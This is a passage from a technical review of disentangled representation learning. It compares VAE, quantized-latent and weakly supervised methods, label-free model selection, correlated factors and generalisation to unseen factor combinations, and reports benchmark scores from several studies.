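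The UDR experiments covered 5,400 models, from six VAE methods with six settings each and 50 seeds per setting on each of three data sets. On the two data sets with suitable labels, UDR's rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four label-based scores. This rose to 0.60 when UDR compared runs across all settings, close to the average correlation of 0.67 among the label-based scores themselves. In one test, the correlation was still 0.51 with only five comparisons per run, compared with 0.61 with 45.

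UDR rankings also correlated with how quickly a reinforcement learning agent learned a later task (correlation 0.56). The agent needed about 66% fewer steps to reach a 90% success rate with the best model than with the worst. This is some evidence for a practical benefit that the 2019 study did not find, though it comes from a single agent and task.

This partly answers the finding that no unsupervised criterion works, since Locatello and colleagues had only tried criteria based on one run at a time. But Duan and colleagues acknowledge that UDR cannot find a single good run among many bad ones. They also acknowledge that it doesn't penalise missing factors, and that models that leave some out often score higher.

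The bigger problem is that runs can agree on the wrong answer. Two runs that both find the same rotation of size and colour get a perfect score of 1. Training on the altered images of Zietlow and colleagues favours one particular entangled code, so it might produce this kind of agreement. Duan and colleagues would accept some such cases, because they regard several descriptions as equally valid, such as describing colour by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. Their view is reasonable if any convenient description will do, but not if the aim is to recover the quantities that produced the images.

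### Stronger biases and more recent results

A fair objection to the 2019 study is that it tested a narrow set of methods. All six were VAEs with the same small convolutional network, and Locatello and colleagues note that some might have done better at regularization strengths outside the range tested. Including more methods and settings would make it harder to choose among them without labels, but it could also raise the best scores, and later methods have raised them.

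*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) drops the VAE's noise and prior. Its quantized-latent autoencoder (QLAE) restricts each latent coordinate to ten learned values and places an unusually strong penalty on large network weights. The decoder must build every picture from these few values per coordinate, and a simple way to do so is to give each value the same meaning wherever it appears. The weight penalty is meant to encourage this simple solution.

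The experiments covered Shapes3D, real MPI3D photographs and two other collections of rendered images, and all methods used a more powerful decoder. The main score, InfoM, is based on each coordinate's information about its main factor as a share of its information about all factors. This share is rescaled so that an even spread across factors scores 0 and a single factor scores 1. The average InfoM was 0.76 for QLAE and 0.59 for the β-VAE. Without the strong weight penalty, QLAE scored 0.63. When all coordinates had to share the same ten values, it scored 0.68.

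Hsu and colleagues worry that QLAE might suit the benchmarks too well, because the benchmarks' factors, like QLAE's latents, take only a few discrete values. They also say they do not understand why it performs so well.

A successor, *Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024), combines three biases. It restricts each coordinate to a fixed set of values, penalises dependence between coordinates, and penalises the decoder's mixed second derivatives. The last penalty discourages one coordinate from changing the effect of another. For example, moving the robot arm should change the picture in much the same way whatever the object's shape.

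Combining existing versions of the three ideas gave almost no improvement over QLAE. One reason is that a network can shrink mixed derivatives by rescaling its coordinates, without separating any factors. Tripod therefore divides the mixed derivatives by the overall size of the second derivatives, after adjusting for the scale of each coordinate. On the same four collections, its average InfoM was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for QLAE in the new experiments. On the MPI3D photographs, DCI disentanglement rose from 0.42 to 0.54, still far from 1.

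Quantization appears to matter most. Allowing 144 values per coordinate instead of 12 lowered InfoM to 0.56, a larger drop than removing either of the other two penalties caused.

Scores for the same method vary a good deal between papers. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026) includes new results for four earlier methods, among them the VQ-VAE, which quantizes whole vectors instead of single coordinates. DCI disentanglement on Shapes3D compares as follows:

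| Method | Hsu and colleagues, 2023 | Hsu and colleagues, 2024 | *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.61 | – | 0.64 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.40 | – | 0.74 |
| QLAE | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Tripod | – | 0.80 | – |

QLAE's score is fairly stable, but its lead over the best older method in the table shrank from 0.20 in 2023 to 0.02 in 2026, mainly because the VQ-VAE's score rose so much. (On InfoM, QLAE still led by about 0.2.) How carefully researchers implement and tune the older methods can therefore affect the results more than switching to a new method does.

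Other recent methods get good results with quite different biases. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) looks for sharp jumps in the density of the codes and tries to align them with the coordinate axes. It scored 0.80 for disentanglement on Shapes3D, above its baselines, even though the jumps in that dataset are not pronounced. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) recombines parts of different images' codes during training and decodes the result with a diffusion model. It found all six factors of Shapes3D, and its DCI scores on Shapes3D and MPI3D were 15.7% to 21.4% higher than the next-best method's.

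*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) tests codes with more components than there are factors, which can easily occur when the true number of factors is unknown. Informativeness on Shapes3D stayed at 0.999 with 10, 20 or 30 components. Completeness fell as the number of components grew, on both Shapes3D and the simulated version of MPI3D, so the same information seems to have spread across more components.

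These results are well above what a typical run achieved in 2019, at least on Shapes3D, but many still depend on labels to choose the model. Hsu and colleagues tuned QLAE and its competitors separately on each data set, using scores computed from labels. For Tripod and its competitors, they also reported results from the point in each training run where InfoM was highest. The comparison is fair because every method was treated the same way, but someone without labels should expect lower scores.

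*Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) follows the 2019 protocol more closely, using ten seeds, a fixed list of penalty strengths and labels only for evaluation. This makes the reported scores more trustworthy, but users still have no way to choose a penalty strength. For Tripod, Hsu and colleagues suggest starting with too few values per coordinate and adding more until reconstruction stops improving. This procedure would need no labels, but it assumes that the true factors are close to the most compact description of the images, and they leave testing the procedure to future work.

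## Experiments that add labels or pairs

A VAE trained on unlabelled images sometimes recovers the right factors, but identifying the successful runs usually takes labels. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models to find out how few labels this takes, and whether the same labels are more useful for training than for selecting models.

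### A hundred labelled images

The experiments used dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D, with unlimited unlabelled images and either 100 or 1,000 labelled ones. A hundred images are about 0.5% of Cars3D and 0.01% of dSprites.

Locatello and colleagues trained 23,040 of the models without labels. For each set of labels and each of four VAE methods, they trained 36 models with different penalty strengths and seeds, then kept the one with the best score on the labelled images. For another 28,800 models, they used 90% of the labelled images in training and the other 10% to choose the model. The remaining 240 were encoders trained only on labelled images.

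To train with labels, they added a penalty to the VAE's objective:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big[z_i \log \sigma(r_i(x)) + (1-z_i)\log(1-\sigma(r_i(x)))\big].$$

Here $z_i$ is the labelled value of factor $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into that range. The penalty is smallest when $\sigma(r_i(x)) = z_i$. For example, if size is the first factor and a square has size 0.25, the first coordinate should be about −1.1. The labels therefore assign each factor to a particular coordinate, which rules out rotated codes.

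Model selection worked well even with 100 labels. MIG and DCI disentanglement, computed on those labels, ranked the models much as most scores computed on 10,000 test labels did. Modularity was again the exception. SAP was less reliable because it needs a classifier for every factor, and the car model in Cars3D has 183 values, so 100 labelled images leave at least 83 of them without an example.

Training with the labels usually worked better still. For a randomly chosen data set and test score, the best of the eight methods was one trained with labels in 70.5% of trials. Locatello and colleagues then made the labels less precise, as a hurried annotator might:

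| Labels on 100 images | Trials won by training with labels |
|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5% |
| Binned, with at most five values per factor | 64.8% |
| Noisy, with a 10% chance that each value is random | 67.5% |
| Partial, with only two factors labelled | 50.0% |

With 1,000 partially labelled images, the last figure rose to 62.6%.

The size of the advantage depends on how the competing models are selected. If SAP selects them, training with 100 exact labels won 72% to 82% of the comparisons, depending on the VAE method. If MIG selects them, the margins are much smaller:

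| Method | 100 exact labels | 1,000 exact labels | 100 partial labels | 100 labels with shuffled values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 53.9% | 74.2% | 34.1% | 33.9% |
| FactorVAE | 64.5% | 75.2% | 46.4% | 39.5% |
| β-TCVAE | 58.5% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 34.4% |
| DIP-VAE-I | 64.9% | 74.8% | 48.4% | 30.5% |

These percentages have standard deviations of 3 to 5 points, so the β-VAE's 53.9% can't be distinguished from a tie. With 1,000 labels, training is clearly better than selection. With partial labels on 100 images, selection is at least as good as training for every method. Locatello and colleagues recommend labelling many factors coarsely rather than a few precisely.

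For the last column, Locatello and colleagues randomly renumbered each factor's values before training, so that the sizes numbered 3 and 4 might be the smallest and the largest. The shuffled labels still identify every value, and the test scores ignore order, yet training with them usually did worse than selection. With so few examples, the network has to interpolate, which it can do only if neighbouring labels belong to similar pictures. Part of the benefit of labels therefore came from an inductive bias, the assumption that their numerical order matters.

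The encoders trained only on labelled images did worse than the methods that also used unlabelled ones. But they were trained on at most 900 images, and only 90 in the smaller setting, so the result shows that unlabelled images help when labels are scarce. We can't infer from it how a β-VAE compares with an encoder trained on a fully labelled collection, which is what most readers would understand by "fully supervised".

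### How Ada-GVAE uses a pair

Pairs of images can take the place of labels. Locatello and colleagues call their pair-averaging method, which builds on the pairing theorem, the adaptive group VAE, or Ada-GVAE. Suppose a pair shows the same blue square in two positions. The encoder returns a mean for each of three coordinates, (0.8, −0.3, 1.2) for one image and (0.9, −0.1, −0.8) for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 throughout. Training then goes through these steps:

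1. Calculate the KL divergence between the two distributions for each coordinate. With equal standard deviations, this is the squared difference between the means divided by $2\sigma^2$, which gives 0.02, 0.08 and 8.
2. Take the midpoint between the smallest and largest divergence, here 4.01. Treat every coordinate below it as shared. In this case, those are the first two.
3. Average the two distributions for each shared coordinate. Both images now have means of 0.85 and −0.2 there, but they keep their own third coordinates.
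4. Decode both codes and update the networks with the usual β-VAE objective, added up over the two images.

After averaging, only the third coordinate can account for the difference between the pictures. If the encoder had put some of the position in the first coordinate, averaging would have erased that information, and the reconstructions would have been worse. The Ada-ML-VAE variant differs only in the averaging step, giving more weight to the more precise distribution.

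The midpoint rule doesn't always detect entanglement. Suppose only position changes, by 2 units. Two coordinates mix size and position through a rotation, and the third holds the colour, which doesn't change and so has a divergence of 0. After a 20-degree rotation, the two mixed coordinates change by 1.88 and 0.68, which gives divergences of 7.1 and 0.9. The midpoint between 0 and 7.1 is about 3.5. Since 0.9 is below it, the method averages the second mixed coordinate along with the colour coordinate, which removes information about position and increases the error. After a 45-degree rotation, both mixed coordinates change by 1.41 and have a divergence of 4. The midpoint between 0 and 4 is 2, so the method averages only the colour coordinate. For pairs like this one, the rule doesn't penalise an even blend, and training must rely on some other bias to separate the factors. Locatello and colleagues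 suggest that inductive biases may limit the harm when the rule misjudges how many factors changed.

### Pairs against single images

To test the method, Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 weakly supervised models and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised ones. They used the same four datasets as in the few-labels experiments, plus the real photographs in MPI3D. The number of factors they redrew within a pair ranged from one to all but one.

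The table gives the median DCI disentanglement when the number of redrawn factors varied at random:

| Data set | Best unsupervised method | Ada-ML-VAE | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| SmallNORB | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Cars3D | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Shapes3D | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D photographs | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

Ada-GVAE almost solved Shapes3D, but it hardly improved on the best unsupervised method for SmallNORB. The comparison also depends on the score used. On MPI3D, Ada-GVAE's median MIG was 0.28, about the same as FactorVAE's 0.29.

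Locatello and colleagues chose their weakly supervised models without labels, selecting those with the lowest reconstruction error after averaging. Averaging damages many entangled codes, so this error helps to choose among models trained on pairs, although reconstruction error doesn't help with single images. Most of the chosen models had $\beta = 1$, so they did not need the extra pressure that the β-VAE puts on the code. Ada-GVAE was competitive even with unsupervised models chosen using labels.

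The method worked best when only one factor changed per pair. As more factors changed, its scores fell towards those of an ordinary β-VAE. This is encouraging for applying the method to video, and it is consistent with the weaker form of the pairing theorem's condition, which allows a single change.

Knowing which factors had changed helped only when none were left out. The older GVAE, which Hosoya introduced in 2019, requires this information and averages all the other coordinates. The information generally improved its results when only one factor changed. When several factors changed but the method was told about only one, it averaged coordinates that should have differed, and its scores fell. They fell most on dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, which have more factors.

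Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the representations were useful for other tasks. Models with lower reconstruction error on pairs tended to predict the factors more accurately and more fairly, meaning that predictions of one factor depended less on another factor designated as sensitive. Classifiers trained on images that all shared one value of an irrelevant factor, such as a single colour, still beat a simple baseline on images with other values, though many lost accuracy. On visual puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, where the solver picks the missing panel of a grid, the better models helped only when training examples were scarce. Most of this evidence consists of correlations among Ada-GVAE models, so it is more useful for choosing among those models than for establishing what disentanglement causes.

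### Pairs and rankings with adversarial networks

Shu and colleagues tested their guarantees with generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has a generator, which turns random codes into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. For weak supervision, they gave the discriminator pairs of images, or images with labels, so the generator had to reproduce the relation between the paired images, or between image and label, as well as the images themselves. They then trained a separate encoder to recover the codes from generated images, and scored that encoder.

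In one set of experiments, Shu and colleagues supervised a single factor of Shapes3D at a time. The theory predicts that labels, rankings, and pairs that share only one factor make the corresponding coordinate consistent, and that pairs that differ in only one factor make it restrictive. The results generally matched these predictions. They also trained on two kinds of pairs with different sets of changing factors, to isolate the factor that the sets had in common. This worked in five of six cases. They traced the one failure to an extra layer in the discriminator, which prevented the GAN from matching the distribution of real pairs.

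The experiments on full disentanglement used pairs or rankings for every factor, and compared the resulting GANs with an unsupervised GAN and a fully labelled GAN whose codes were the true factor values. By almost every score on five data sets, the weakly supervised GANs beat the unsupervised one. In some cases they also beat the fully labelled one, so a fully labelled control is not necessarily an upper limit. The pairs can't have provided more information than the labels, because anyone with the labels can construct the pairs. The advantage over the fully labelled GAN must come from how easily each version trains, or from how the encoder and the score treat its output.

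In the single-factor experiments, the supervision for each of the 864 models guaranteed either consistency or restrictiveness for its target factor, but not both. Yet when Shu and colleagues measured both properties for every factor, they found the puzzling result that the two were strongly correlated. They concluded that the models' inductive bias must be responsible, and left the reason as an open question.

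The property without a guarantee often appears anyway, possibly because counterexamples are harder for a network to learn. In the rotated model, where shape and colour turn into each other as size increases, the generator has to learn a twist that a disentangled generator doesn't need. Nobody has shown that this is the cause. Shu and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers saw the correlation and wrongly concluded that labelling a factor is enough to disentangle it. They also found exceptions in a public library of trained models. In one, a coordinate determined the object's colour but also changed other properties. In another, a coordinate changed only the colour, but the colour it produced depended on the rest of the code.

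### Correlated factors

The experiments above all drew the factors independently. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) instead trained 4,260 models on data in which two factors were correlated. In one version of Shapes3D, for example, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles.

When generative factors are correlated, a VAE with an independent prior can fit the data better with an entangled code than with a disentangled one. Suppose large squares tend to be red. If size and colour have separate, independent coordinates, the decoder will produce large blue squares more often than they occur in the data. An entangled code can reproduce the correlation. Träuble and colleagues prove that such a model can match the data perfectly only if it is entangled, provided that a smooth invertible map can turn the correlated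 factors into independent codes. In the original impossibility theorem, by contrast, entangled and disentangled models fit equally well.

We can calculate how much worse from their proof. The loss in average log-likelihood is the KL divergence between the true distribution of the factors and the one the model implies. For a disentangled model, the smallest possible loss is the mutual information between the factors. For two Gaussian factors, that is only about 0.05 nats per image at a correlation of 0.3, but 0.83 at a correlation of 0.9. A network's other biases could plausibly outweigh the loss at 0.3 but not at 0.9.

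The experiments on Shapes3D fit this pattern. Träuble and colleagues measured how strongly two factors share coordinates, with higher scores meaning more entanglement. They controlled the correlation through $\sigma$, the typical deviation from a straight-line relation, as a fraction of the factors' range:

| Data set and correlated factors | σ = 0.2 (strongest) | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
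|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D, the arm's two angles | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Uncorrelated pairs of factors scored about 0.09 on Shapes3D, 0.13 on dSprites and 0.16 on MPI3D. Strong correlation therefore had a large effect on Shapes3D and a small one on the other two, where unsupervised models separate the factors poorly anyway. When size and viewing angle were strongly correlated in Shapes3D, one coordinate typically followed the main trend, in which both increased together, and another followed deviations from it. Standard scores averaged over all the factors did not reveal the problem.

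A few labels removed much of the entanglement. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to find the two entangled coordinates, fitted a linear regression from them to the two correlated factors, and replaced the coordinates with the regression's predictions. On Shapes3D with the strongest correlation, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels, it fell only slightly further, to 0.15. The linear method fails if the two factors are spread over more coordinates, or if a factor such as colour has no natural order, though a small neural network can help in these cases.

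Pairs worked even better. Ada-GVAE often reached a perfect DCI disentanglement score on Shapes3D, however strong the correlation. The two images in each pair differed in one factor. When that factor was one of the correlated ones, Träuble and colleagues redrew it from the values that normally occur with the other factor's value. The pairs therefore never contained an unusual combination, such as a very large object at a very small angle, and the redrawn value usually differed only slightly from the original.

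But in every such pair, the size changed while the viewing angle stayed exactly the same. In ordinary video, two factors are often correlated because something changes them together. For example, a ball rolling away gets smaller and higher in the picture. If size and height always change together, no pair of frames isolates either one. The experiment therefore shows only that pairs can overcome correlation between images when the factors vary separately within pairs.

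Łazęcka (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, points out that even with full labels, supervised methods cannot have both one-to-one alignment and independent coordinates when the factors are correlated. If size and colour are correlated, a code that contains exactly those two quantities has correlated coordinates, so making the coordinates independent means altering at least one of the quantities. Alignment is the more important property for recovering generative factors. Łazęcka derives formulas for adjusting a trained network's representation to different compromises between alignment and independence, and applies them to image models such as CLIP and DINOv2.

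### Are the comparisons fair?

The experiments all show that a small amount of extra information helps. They are much less useful for ranking the types of supervision, because other things changed along with the type.

Model selection is the easiest problem to overlook. The few-labels experiments show that 100 labels are often enough to pick a good model from a group of 36, so an unsupervised method whose reported score depends on tuning with labels belongs with the methods that use a few labels. In the pairs experiments, the weakly supervised models had a label-free selection rule, but the unsupervised models in the main comparison had no equivalent. It would have been fairer to choose the unsupervised models by how well they agreed with other runs, as Duan and colleagues proposed in 2019.

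*Position* (2026), a paper about claims of unsupervised learning from images, makes a broader version of this criticism. It proposes that researchers disclose the prior knowledge their methods require, including how they filtered the images and whether they favoured pictures centred on one object. It also objects to directly comparing methods that make weak assumptions with those that make strong ones, because such comparisons can discourage work on relaxing the assumptions.

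The pairs came from complete labels. To make two pictures that differed only in size, the experimenters had to set every other factor to the same value. The learner didn't see those values, but it benefited from the experimenters' perfect control over them. Two photographs taken a moment apart may also differ in shadows, focus and background, which nobody counted as factors. Some later work accepts this limitation and gets its pairs from simulation. *Transferring disentangled representations* (2024) describes training Ada-GVAE on synthetic pairs and then adapting it to images without factor labels. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) applies the same approach to microscopy. Because the microscope images had no factor labels, the researchers could measure disentanglement after the transfer only on the synthetic images.

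The learners also received very different amounts of information. Shapes3D has 480,000 combinations of factor values, so a complete label carries about 19 bits, and 100 labels carry about 1,900. A single Ada-GVAE run draws millions of pairs. Each pair carries little information about any one factor, but together they may constrain the code far more than 100 labels do. Shu and colleagues also specified which factor was shared or changed in each pair they used to train their GANs. Locatello and colleagues found broadly similar scores for Ada-GVAE and those GANs, but warned against strong conclusions because both the experimental conditions and the supervision differed.

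Finally, researchers use "fully supervised" and "unsupervised" differently. The "fully supervised" encoder in the few-labels experiments had 90 or 900 training images, while Shu and colleagues' fully labelled GAN had the factor values for all of its images. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of realistic simulations, applies "unsupervised" to methods that use several views or known changes of domain, which are weakly supervised by the definitions used here.

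### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Some newer comparisons remove some of these differences. In *CausalVerse*, four weakly supervised or self-supervised methods and a supervised control start from the same network and use the same optimiser settings. The supervised control learns to predict the factor values directly, which makes it a better reference point than an encoder with 90 images. However, the shared network was pretrained on ImageNet, which usually means training on class labels. If so, even the methods without factor labels started with substantial supervision, and training on class labels can leave much information about other factors in a representation.

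*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses the same benchmark but changes only the training task, keeping the constraints that are supposed to identify the factors. Contrastive learning, which brings the codes of related images together and pushes others apart, got clearly different scores from a task based on clustering the codes. If the task alone can make such a difference, an experiment that changes both the task and the supervision can't show that the supervision caused the result.

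Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from pairs of images in *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026). Contrastive methods reward the network for giving both images the same code, so it can benefit from discarding any factor that changed. Their method, AdaSSL, computes an extra vector from the two images to describe the change, and uses it to adjust the first image's code before comparing it with the second's. It also penalises the vector for carrying too much information, since the vector could otherwise copy the second image's code.

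On 3DIdent, a dataset of rendered objects, neither the β-VAE nor Ada-GVAE identified the factors well, although Ada-GVAE's code was reasonably disentangled. Standard self-supervised methods trained on natural pairs recovered more of the factors but entangled them more. AdaSSL recovered fine details better and produced more disentangled codes than the methods it was compared with. Ada-GVAE's success on Shapes3D therefore depended on the images and the training method as well as on the pairs.

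None of these comparisons uses the same images, network, selection rule and annotation effort for every type of learner. A simple way to equalise the effort would be to fix the number of human judgements. On Shapes3D, 600 judgements would be enough to label all six factors in 100 images, or to rank 600 pairs of images, each by one factor. The unsupervised learner could use its 600 judgements to choose a model, so that the annotation effort behind that choice would at least be counted.

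## Experiments on factor values and combinations absent from training

The experiments so far mostly tested networks on factor values and combinations that also appeared in training. A network can pass such tests by interpolating between similar examples, without learning how a factor affects pictures in general. Tests on values or combinations left out of training are harder. For example, we could train a network on small red, small blue and large blue squares, then test it on large red ones.

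### One test for every kind of supervision

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues ran tests of this kind on 17 unsupervised, weakly supervised and fully supervised approaches in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021). They trained more than 2,000 models on dSprites, Shapes3D, the real photographs in MPI3D and a new dataset, CelebGlow. They created CelebGlow's 216,000 images by using a generative network to vary the smile, age and hair colour of 1,000 artificial faces in six steps each.

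They split each data set in four ways, always keeping about 30% of the images for training. The arm in MPI3D has two angles, each with 40 positions numbered from 0 to 39, and for these the splits worked as follows:

| Split | Images left out of training |
|---|---|
| Random | A random 70% |
| Composition | Those with both angles above position 5 |
| Interpolation | Those with either angle at position 5, 15, 24 or 34 |
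| Extrapolation | Those with either angle above position 35 |

The interpolation and extrapolation splits also left out some object colours, background colours and camera heights. The composition split is severe. Every position of each angle occurs in training, but when one angle is at position 20, the other is always between 0 and 5.

Four of the 17 approaches learned an encoder without factor labels. The β-VAE learned from single images, while Ada-GVAE, SlowVAE and permutation-contrastive learning (PCL) learned from pairs. Schott and colleagues then froze each encoder and used all the labels in the training split to train a small read-out network to predict the factors from the ten-number code. The other 13 approaches trained the whole network on the labels, three of them after pretraining on ImageNet. All 17 used the same factor labels, but only the other 13 used them to train the encoder.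 Schott and colleagues also used labels to choose settings for the label-free methods that had settings to tune.

The table gives the average $R^2$ on the MPI3D photographs for eight of the approaches. A score of 0 means an approach does no better than always predicting a factor's mean, and a negative score means it does worse.

| Approach | Encoder learned from | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
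|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | Single images | 0.79 | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| Ada-GVAE | Pairs | 0.65 | −0.03 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| SlowVAE | Pairs | 0.89 | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| PCL | Pairs | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Small convolutional network | Labels | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| DenseNet | Labels | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | ImageNet, then labels | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

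All eight did much worse on the other three splits than on the random one. The best scores among the 17 were 0.49 on composition, 0.72 on interpolation and 0.54 on extrapolation. The composition and interpolation scores came from a pretrained DenseNet whose training was so unstable that it averaged 0.44 on the random split.

The small convolutional network gives the fairest comparison between kinds of supervision because it has the same architecture as the four label-free encoders. It did better than all four on every split of MPI3D, but on dSprites SlowVAE extrapolated better, scoring 0.67 against the network's 0.58. Squares and ellipses in dSprites look the same at several rotations, which makes some labels impossible to predict. When Schott and colleagues limited rotation to a quarter turn, the two methods scored 0.77 and 0.78. Training the encoder on labels therefore does not always help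 on held-out tests.

Results on Shapes3D were much better. Almost every approach scored above 0.9 on composition, including the β-VAE with nearly 1.00, and interpolation scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.99. Only extrapolation was still difficult, with scores between 0.25 and 0.68. Schott and colleagues suggest that this is because the floor, walls and object stay in much the same place in every picture, so a network can predict the floor's colour from a fixed group of pixels. In MPI3D it has to find the arm before it can predict the colour of the object at its tip. Real photographs don't seem to be the problem, since scores on a simulated version of MPI3D were similar.

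### Predictions drift towards the training mean

To find out which factors the errors came from, Schott and colleagues also ran tests in which only one factor took an unseen value. Most of the error came from that factor. The networks still predicted the other factors about as well as on the random split, though results varied more between runs.

For that factor, the networks tended to predict values within the range they had seen in training. Schott and colleagues measured this by dividing the prediction's distance from the factor's mean by the true value's distance from it. For example, if the training positions run from 0 to 35 with a mean of 17.5, and the network predicts 33 for an arm at position 38, the ratio is 15.5/20.5, or about 0.76. Nearly all the ratios for the supervised and pretrained networks were below 1. Different architectures also made similar mistakes. Outside CelebGlow,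 their predictions for the unseen values correlated with one another at 0.57 or higher, but with the true values at −0.48 or lower.

Some of these errors are unavoidable because of how the data sets number their colours. MPI3D numbers its three background colours 0, 1 and 2 in no natural order. The extrapolation split leaves out the third, and the correct prediction for it is 2, but the network cannot infer that number from the images. In Shapes3D, the ten hues go round the colour wheel, and the split leaves out the last two. These lie between the last training hue (7) and the first (0), so a prediction between 0 and 7 is reasonable, but it is scored as a failure to extrapolate.

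This objection doesn't explain the poor results for composition on MPI3D. That split restricts only the arm's two angles, which have a natural order, and every value of each angle occurs in training.

### Why identifiability doesn't guarantee success here

An identifiability theorem compares models that produce the same distribution of training images. Suppose that no large red squares occur in training. Two mixing functions could agree on every other combination of factors, while one draws a large red square correctly and the other draws a circle in its place. Both produce the same training images with the same probabilities, so neither the images nor any labels or pairs taken from them can distinguish the two functions. A learner could therefore recover size and colour perfectly from every training image and still have no basis for interpreting a large red square.

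*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) sets a requirement on the set of allowed mixing functions. Any two functions in the set that agree on the combinations seen in training, up to harmless changes, must also agree on the unseen combinations. The set of all smooth invertible functions is far too large to meet this requirement.

Some assumptions in earlier theorems do, in principle, constrain the mixing function beyond the training data. The 2026 theorem of Simon and colleagues, for example, assumes that the function is real-analytic, so two allowed functions can't agree exactly on the training combinations and differ elsewhere. But they can differ imperceptibly on the training images and greatly on the others. With a finite sample and an imperfect fit, the assumption therefore does little to prevent large errors on combinations absent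 from training.

### Does a failed test mean that the factors were not recovered?

Schott and colleagues conclude that no model learned to invert the process that generated the images. This is correct if the inverse has to work for every possible factor value, but it doesn't show that the networks failed to recover the factors of the images they trained on. The small convolutional network's $R^2$ of 0.998 on the random split suggests that it did recover them.

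The label-free approaches could have failed at the encoder or at the read-out. To test the read-out, Schott and colleagues trained it on an oracle representation, the true factors themselves, sometimes with their signs flipped. The read-out achieved an $R^2$ above 0.99 on every split, so it can handle unseen values and combinations if the encoder represents them in this simple form.

However, most identifiability theorems allow a learned coordinate to differ from the true factor by more than a change of sign. If a coordinate holds the cube of the size, for example, the read-out has to learn a cube root, and the training data cover only part of that curve. The read-out could then predict large sizes badly even though the encoder represented all sizes consistently. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle experiment doesn't cover this kind of nonlinear rescaling. A low extrapolation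 score is therefore weak evidence against the encoder.

Failure on composition is stronger evidence. If each coordinate depended on one factor in the same way for every image, all its values would already have occurred in training, and a read-out that treated the coordinates separately would not need to extrapolate. The near-zero scores on MPI3D suggest that the coordinates related to the factors differently when the arm was at an unseen combination of angles, although the coordinates could still have been correct for the training images.

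Across the four label-free approaches, DCI disentanglement correlated with the read-out's performance at 0.63. The correlation varied between data sets and splits, and it was not statistically significant for composition on Shapes3D. Schott and colleagues calculated the disentanglement score from both training and test images, so part of the correlation may reflect that a code is easier to read if it remains disentangled on the test images. The correlation doesn't show that disentanglement on the training images alone would be enough for the read-out to perform well. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship between disentanglement and generalisation to new combinations as unclear.

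Classifiers that predict factors from a learned code can do worse than chance on combinations absent from training. In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023), a classifier using the code of a β-VAE identified shapes in dSprites with 82% accuracy on a random test set. On unseen combinations of shape and size, its accuracy was 0%, whereas guessing among the three shapes would give about 33%. On MPI3D, which has only two object sizes, accuracy for size fell from 77% to 4%, whereas guessing would give about 50%. Scores this far below chance suggest that the classifiers had learned which shapes and sizes occurred together in training and ruled out other combinations.

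### Decoders that receive the true factors

Decoders fail in a similar way. *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) studied how well VAEs reconstruct images with unseen combinations of factors. According to the summary in *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), highly disentangled models succeeded when training left out a single combination of all the factors, such as a heart of one size, rotation and position. They failed when training left out every image that combined certain values of some factors, such as all hearts on the right side of the image.

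Montero and colleagues got the same result when they gave the decoder perfectly disentangled codes, so a poor encoder can't be the whole explanation. The difference between the two conditions may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. *Lost in Latent Space* suggests that the studies that reported success may have left only a few combinations out of training.

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) investigated the cause with a much simpler task. A network receives two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, through separate inputs and has to draw a blurred spot at that position in an $N \times N$ pixel image. In one version, training includes no spots in a central square, although every value of $x$ and every value of $y$ occurs elsewhere.

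When given a position in the region missing from training, the networks drew several spots instead of one. The output resembled an overlay of training images that shared either the requested $x$ or the requested $y$. Liang and colleagues measured how each layer responded to the two coordinates and found that information about them was separate at the input but became mixed as it passed through the network.

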